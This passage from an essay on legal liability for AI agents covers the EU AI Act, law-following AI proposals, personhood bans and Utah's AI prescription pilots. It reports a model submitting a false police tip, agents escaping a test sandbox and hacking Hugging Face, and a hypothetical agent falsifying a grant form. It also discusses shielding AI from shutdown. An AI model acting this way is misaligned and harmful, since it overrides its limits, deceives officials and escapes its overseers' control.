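Assembly Bill 316 prevents all three from blaming the agent's autonomy, but the developer and the firm can still blame each other. The hotel will need records from both to find out what happened, and an expert to read them could easily cost more than $12,000. The cyclist has the same problem, but she can at least use the traffic light to establish what the car should have done. If a human employee of the firm had cancelled the bookings to please a customer, the firm would probably have owed the money without any dispute about how he was trained.

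### Who has which duties under the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, the AI Act gives companies duties to fulfil before anything goes wrong. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The Act's term "operator" covers both, as well as product manufacturers, importers, distributors and providers' authorised representatives. All of these are people or organisations, so software cannot be an operator under the Act, although it can be under Michigan's traffic code.

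Most of the Act's detailed duties concern high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its records, and report serious problems. This division makes sense because the provider knows how the system works and the deployer sees what it does each day.

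The EU AI Act is harder to apply to an agent with no single purpose. In the hotel example, the developer would have separate duties as the provider of the underlying model. The travel firm would probably be the provider of the booking agent, because it offers the agent under its own name. The customer has no duties under the Act, because she is using the agent for a personal trip. If a bank later used the same agent to assess people's creditworthiness, that use would be high-risk. The bank could take on the provider's duties by changing the agent's intended purpose, but it might lack the technical information needed to fulfil them.

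National law and the new Product Liability Directive, not the Act, determine who compensates a victim. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The limit of that exemption matters because the best-known incidents of 2026 happened while AI companies were running their own agents.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

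On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an open-ended assignment to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form as though it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police. The department learned of it 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them.

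When an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a fake tip about an unsolved homicide, it was clear which company was responsible, because Anthropic had built the model, deployed it and given it the assignment. Police officials met Anthropic representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). Anthropic published a report and said it was changing its training. The company answered for the tip in that sense, but no reported claim or charge has tested whether the law required it to.

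A criminal charge would be difficult. In Pennsylvania, it is an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. A human who sent this tip would very likely be guilty. But nobody at Anthropic is reported to have known about the tip when the model sent it, so there may be nobody to convict, as with some fatal crashes.

A civil claim would fail because the tip never left the spam folder and so caused no harm. Even if detectives had spent a week on it, the city might still have struggled to recover their wages, because US courts often refuse to let governments sue for the cost of ordinary public services. If the tip had led police to arrest an innocent man it named, he would have had a real injury, but he would also have needed to show that Anthropic was careless in letting a model fill in forms on strangers' websites. It seems he could argue this,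 because filling in a form is an obvious thing to do on a page that contains one.

Anthropic would now struggle to claim that another false tip was unforeseeable, because its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action. The report describes the impact of the known cases as minimal. Liability law could therefore discourage companies from publishing such reports, although a company that kept quiet might face a different claim, as OpenAI has found.

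### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state therefore does not need to prove what any agent intended.

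The suit makes two claims. The first is public nuisance, which allows a public authority to ask a court to stop conduct that endangers or disturbs a whole community, in this case everyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet. The second is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it tested its models. Like the Cruise prosecution, this second claim concerns what the company told people.

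Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson responded by saying the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. The point about other labs could help OpenAI if it shows that the company's precautions were normal for the industry, but it could also hurt OpenAI because a problem every lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable.

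No court has yet tested these allegations, and it is uncertain whether nuisance law fits. In 2017 a California appeal court applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was dangerous. The state will probably have to show that OpenAI knew something comparable. The complaint cites the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade and its admission that it has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The dates of those incidents will matter, since one that came to light in August cannot show what the company knew in July.

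Assembly Bill 316 may make little difference to this case. It covers harm to "the plaintiff", and the plaintiff is the people of California rather than Hugging Face, so OpenAI could dispute whether the bill applies. But the state's case rests on the company's decisions, and a defence based on the agents' autonomy would do little to rebut it.

The size of any penalty is also uncertain, because it depends on how a court counts violations. California is seeking fines of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each person who read a misleading statement, and a million people had read one, the total would be $2.5 billion.

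The suit would not decide what OpenAI owes Hugging Face, which would have to claim its own losses. It also would not decide whether anyone committed a crime. The main US federal law against hacking generally requires intentional access without permission, and there is no public evidence that a human at OpenAI intended the break-in.

The state also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the alleged practices, and it is asking for an injunction, a court order to change how the company works. The injunction could matter more than the fines because it could make OpenAI test its models differently. But the state has to persuade a judge first, because OpenAI didn't need a permit to run its tests. Waymo already needed a permit, which California's DMV could use to keep the company off the freeways.

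## Would it help to make a general-purpose AI agent the legal operator?

A legislature could easily adapt Alabama's section on automated driving by replacing "automated driving system" with "AI agent", which would make software the legal operator of whatever it is using. But making software the legal operator of a vehicle relied on rules and institutions that mostly existed before the software did, and few of these exist for general-purpose agents.

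### What driving already had

| What designation relied on | Automated car | General-purpose agent | Could lawmakers supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | Driving | Whatever the user asks for | Only by narrowing the agent |
| A written code for the role | Traffic code | Any law that the task touches | No |
| A bounded domain | Certain roads, speeds and weather | Any program or website it can reach | Partly, by limiting its access |
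| Approval before use | Common for driverless services | Usually none | Yes, for particular uses |
| An identifiable machine | Number plate | Often nothing an outsider can check | Yes, with a register and identifiers |
| One company controlling the software | Usual for robotaxis | Developer, deployer and user each control a part | Only where a company hosts the agent |
| Compulsory insurance | Normal for cars | Rare | Yes, up to a limit |
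| A safe fallback | Stopping | Depends on the task | Not in general |

The biggest difficulty is that no one has written a code for the "operator" of a computer task. When Michigan made the automated driving system (ADS) the driver, it could apply a body of rules already written for drivers. Some statutes regulate applicants, others sellers or employers, and an agent might act in all these roles in one day. A general designation would either have no effect or trigger thousands of provisions whose drafters never considered software. The legislature would have to go through them role by role.

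Stopping is also less useful for a general-purpose agent than for a robotaxi. A stationary robotaxi can block an ambulance, but it is usually safer than one that keeps driving badly. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave the database unusable, and one that stops on the last day to apply for a benefit may cause its user to lose it. A company could make the agent ask before doing anything irreversible, but the agent would have to recognise which actions are irreversible.

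Lawmakers could require companies to register agents that do certain kinds of work, give each agent an identifier that websites can check, keep logs and carry insurance. Insurers would struggle to set a price because the same agent could cause very different losses, from overspending on a hotel room to breaking into the hotel's computers. Registration would also miss people who download a model and run it at home. Their agents could be harder to detect than cars without number plates, because a website may not be able to tell an unregistered agent from a human visitor.

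### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, a status they call "legal actor". The law would attribute an agent's actions to the agent itself and require it to obey much the same rules as a human, but would not have to give it any rights. They argue that an agent could have duties without rights, since small children already have rights with few duties. They acknowledge that the historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model.

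Developers would build agents that refuse illegal instructions from their users. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to find the relevant law, follow changes to it and consult lawyers in hard cases. Such an agent might read a new rule itself, without needing a software update, which partly answers the objection that a legal duty placed on software doesn't guide anyone's behavior.

One objection is that an agent is still a tool, and nobody blames a knife for a stabbing. One reply is that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. That is a reason to give the knife this feature, but it is less clear that the knife, rather than its maker, should have the duty.

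Their enforcement proposals do place duties on humans and companies, with the agent's own legal duties setting the standard. A legislature could require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, or make deployers liable whenever their agents break it. It could also regulate people who possess or use lawless agents. If an agent tricked someone into a contract, a court could let the victim cancel it. The government's AI agents could refuse to deal with agents that lack an identifier showing they had passed a test of whether they follow the law.

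For some government work, they would require an agent to reach a minimum test score before it is deployed. The threat of damages is weak there because immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, and software that never refuses an unlawful order could make abuse of power easier. They are unsure how much advance approval private agents should need, since requiring it could slow innovation and restrict personal liberty.

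*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that trained AI systems are not code in the conventional sense, so developers can't reduce their behaviour to fixed rules or simply program them to obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents won't follow the law by default, which is one reason they want testing. They also point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited illegal activity in early 2025. The following year, agents running on the company's experimental models broke into Hugging Face. A duty of reasonable care doesn't require perfection, but the proposal depends on tests that predict how an agent will behave later. Waymo's school bus fault shows how easily testing can miss a rare failure.

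An agent could also obey every law and still cause trouble. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when humans take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a resident may lawfully object to a planning application, but an agent that filed 40,000 objections overnight would leave the planning office unable to do its work, even if each one was lawful.

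### Real duties or an imaginary human?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act puts no duties on software and instead compares the car with an imaginary human driver. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025), O'Keefe, who was also lead author on the law-following proposal, calls this kind of comparison the "Fictive Approach" and argues that real duties would sometimes work better.

His main reason is that agents may act in ways no human can. They may copy themselves, delegate work to the copies, talk to hundreds of people at once or erase their own memories. A judge would struggle to decide whether a human who did the same would have broken the law. This is hardly a problem for cars, because humans drive them too. A court could often compare an agent with a company instead of one human, since a firm with 300 clerks can also talk to hundreds of people at once. It is harder to find a company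 equivalent for erasing a memory, though shredding files comes close.

O'Keefe also argues that the comparison can't work for new laws that apply only to AI, because a human could never break them. That is true, but a legislature could impose such laws on companies instead, for example by forbidding them to run agents that delete their own logs.

O'Keefe's remaining argument is that a victim who wants a company to pay for its agent's wrongs, as it would for an employee's, must point to a duty that the agent breached. He concedes that a court could imagine a human employee here too, but thinks giving the agent a real duty would avoid that extra step. The two methods would probably produce the same result, and imagining a human employee requires a smaller change to the law.

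### Judging the people behind the agent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) note that much of the law depends on intent. Current AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do, so a company might escape liability by replacing staff with software. They would apply objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of intent.

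Liability for false statements about public figures in the United States generally requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If an AI agent invents and publishes an accusation of bribery, perhaps nobody knew it was false. Under an objective standard, liability would depend on whether the company took reasonable precautions against invented accusations. Ayres and Balkin regard the people who design, deploy and use AI as the real parties in interest. They think replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not generally reduce anyone's duty of care.

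When AI agents cause harm, it can be hard to find a person who was careless. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines a founder who hires a team of AI agents instead of staff, gives them initial instructions and leaves them to act without human oversight. It notes that it may be hard to hold the founder liable for what they do next. A defender of objective standards could answer that leaving the agents unsupervised was careless. That argument works if the danger was foreseeable, but a victim still has to prove that it was, and the founder may have followed the developer's advice.

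Objective standards would also be harsh in criminal law, because someone could go to prison for a risk that never occurred to her. A legislature could use them for damages and civil penalties and still require a guilty mind for serious crimes.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose that courts sometimes treat an agent's conduct as intentional, based on a list of factors and only for particular legal purposes. They separate this from the question of legal status, and conclude that attributing conduct achieves the practical aims of personhood proposals. Under their approach, the company in the false bribe case could lose even though no employee had meant to lie.

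### Property, contracts and a truce

Salib and Goldstein (2026) would go much further and let AI systems make contracts, own property and bring tort claims, as companies can. They want to prevent catastrophic conflict between humans and much more capable future systems. They argue that if AI systems have no legal rights, each side would do best by disempowering or destroying the other, even though fighting would harm both.

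Suppose, using invented numbers, that peace is worth 3 to each side, a successful surprise attack 4, being the victim of one 0, and open conflict 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1 instead of 3. If trade raises the value of peace to 5 for each side, attacking a peaceful partner is no longer better than keeping the peace. Attacking is still better if the partner is about to attack, so the rights help only if each side trusts the other to keep the peace.

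A Lawfare article points out that companies and nation-states already have these rights. An AI system with property could also pay damages, which no ADS can do. But someone could give an agent $100 and send it to do dangerous work, much as people set up shell companies with no assets. The law would therefore have to require capital or insurance.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objects that if AI systems had rights, humans would not be allowed to shut them down. Future of Citizenship's *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes him and replies that human rights law has always balanced competing rights, so rights for AI need not override human safety. One could add that courts can dissolve companies even though companies have a right to own property. But a contract is worth little to an AI system that the other party may delete tomorrow. If the argument about trade is right,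 AI systems would probably need some protection against arbitrary shutdown, which is what worries Bengio.

Salib and Goldstein admit that these rights are "not a panacea" and consider duties for AI systems as a further step. They think the rights have to come first, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues would start with duties and leave the question of rights open. For the agents that book hotels today, the case for duties is easier to follow because it doesn't depend on software having something to lose.

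### A bundle that lawmakers can take apart

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that society can divide and reassemble for different kinds of AI, rather than as all or nothing. An ownerless agent that causes harm might need obligations like a ship's, so that victims have something to sue. An AI that people feel bound to care for might instead be treated like a river that the law protects. The bundle should make an agent "addressable", meaning others can identify it and hold it to its obligations.

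This approach is more flexible than giving every agent the same status, but legal status is useful only if someone responds to claims against the agent. Shruti Rajagopalan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. Her examples include the Roman corporate body, the Hindu idol, the Islamic charitable endowment and the river. An AI agent, by contrast, can act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human in charge.

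A supporter of the bundle could include a human representative and a deposit among the obligations. That would meet most of Rajagopalan's objection, but nearly all of the bundle's effect would then come from those two requirements. An agent with no owner has nobody to appoint a representative or pay a deposit. Authorities could probably only try to shut it down or block its access to payments and websites.

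### Can a state ban AI persons and still have AI drivers?

Some American legislatures have acted to prevent AI personhood before any court could recognise it, starting with Idaho in 2022. According to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the Idaho bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The resulting section, reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but does not affect existing companies and municipalities.

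Utah's law, enacted in May 2024 according to AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2026) lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects among the things the restriction covers. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts broadly similar bills in twelve states, and four that have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

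Tennessee's traffic code also makes the ADS the driver. That would not conflict with the state's new law even if the law used Utah's wording, because designating software as the driver doesn't make it a legal person. A ban on AI personhood could even help a prosecutor if a company argued that its software was a separate person responsible for its own driving, though the ban would not identify who should pay.

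The bans would block Salib and Goldstein's proposal if its three rights amount to personhood. Missouri's bill removes most of the doubt about this because, according to Fox News, it would prevent AI from owning property or holding corporate roles. The duties that O'Keefe and colleagues propose should survive the bans, because their definition of a legal person requires both rights and duties. But a court that sees personhood as a divisible bundle of rights and duties might count even one duty as part of it. A legislature that wants to impose duties on AI agents should therefore specify that the ban doesn't cover those duties.

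The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises such laws as premature and as permanently closing the question. A legislature can repeal its own statute, so "permanently" is too strong, but repeal may be unlikely soon in Oklahoma, where the House passed its bill 94 to 2.

### Who signs the prescription?

Utah forbids officials to recognise AI as a legal person, but it lets AI do part of a doctor's job. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company and the relevant regulator to relax a state rule for a limited time. The office's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, allows a company called Doctronic to use AI to renew existing prescriptions from a fixed list of drugs. The permission goes to the company, which is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system.

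The original plan had three phases. A physician would check each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. Physicians would review every decision after the fact for the next 1,000 patients, and then 5 to 10 per cent of decisions each month. The state later required 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group could leave the first phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This change is sensible because 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets are little evidence of how well the system handles antidepressants.

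In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board objected that every refill requires clinical judgment, since a patient may have new side effects or need a different dose. The state refused, explaining that a physician was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

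In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommendations and about 65 disagreements. If the disagreement rate never improved, a 5 to 10 per cent sample would catch only three to six of those. Not every disagreement is dangerous, and the company must meet benchmarks to advance. Still, the board's concern applies much more to the last phase than to the first.

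A newer pilot lets Nolla Health's system issue first prescriptions for mild acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then review the system's decisions daily for 500 patients, then check a weekly sample. The system can choose only preapproved creams and similar treatments. The pilot ends in October 2027.

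These pilots have most of the conditions that designation relied on for cars. The system has one task and a limited domain, the state approves it beforehand, and one company controls it. The company must carry insurance or insure itself, and the AI must hand difficult cases to a physician, much as a self-driving car must pull over. Even so, Utah hasn't made the AI the prescriber, and every prescription goes out under a human physician's name and licence.

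Naming a physician as the prescriber may provide less accountability than it appears to. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that licensing standards for these professionals are unchanged, but under the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division won't enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only involvement is being the named prescriber. This keeps her from becoming a moral crumple zone, blamed for decisions she never saw. But with her licence at less risk, she also has less reason to object if the system deteriorates. Patients can still sue, and the state can end the agreement at any time, so the company has the stronger reason to keep the system safe.

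A bill in Congress would come closer to designation. U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) would let AI count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if a state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved or cleared it. PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as still in committee. The bill would help because Utah can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, although the FDA had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. But a state that used the new power would still have to decide who compensates a patient and whose licence is at risk, because the bill's two conditions don't determine either.

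### One false application under four laws

A baker with three employees asks a general-purpose agent to apply for a $20,000 city grant that is open only to businesses with at least five employees. The agent reads the rules, writes "five" on the form, certifies that the answer is true and files it. The baker never looks at the form, and auditors discover the lie a year later.

Under today's general attribution rules, the application would probably count as hers, so the city could demand the money back. A charge of knowingly making a false statement would fail, because neither she nor anyone at the company knew the statement was false. If the agent had done the same for 300 businesses, the city would have paid out $6 million and would have no permit to suspend.

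Suppose a statute makes the agent the operator and does nothing else. The baker could argue that the agent made the statement and that the agent, which can't pay, should bear any penalty. The city should still recover the grant, since she was never entitled to it. But a baker who had told the agent to write "five" could try the same argument. This problem arises much less with cars, because passengers don't choose the manoeuvres. With an agent, the user's instruction may itself be the offence, so a law that protects users as a group would also protect dishonest ones.

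If a company had to register as the provider of any agent that files official forms, the city could report the false answer to that company. The company would have to correct the agent and could face a penalty or suspension, while a user who supplied the lie would remain liable for it. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' approach, the agent itself would also have a duty not to certify anything false. The city could then cancel the application because the agent broke that duty, and pursue the developer for failing to build an agent that complied with it.

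| Law | Who repays the grant | Who can face a penalty | Who must correct the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | Baker | Baker, if she knew | Nobody automatically |
| Agent is the operator, with nothing more | Baker, perhaps after a dispute | Possibly nobody | Nobody |
| Registered provider | Baker | Provider, and the baker if she supplied the lie | Provider |
| Duties for the agent and its developer | Baker | Developer if careless, and the baker if she supplied the lie | Developer |

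Registering the provider solves most of the city's problem without giving the software any legal role. Registration could start with agents that file forms with public bodies, because those bodies can refuse applications from unregistered agents. An agent that files as if it were the baker would still get through, so the city would have to keep auditing.
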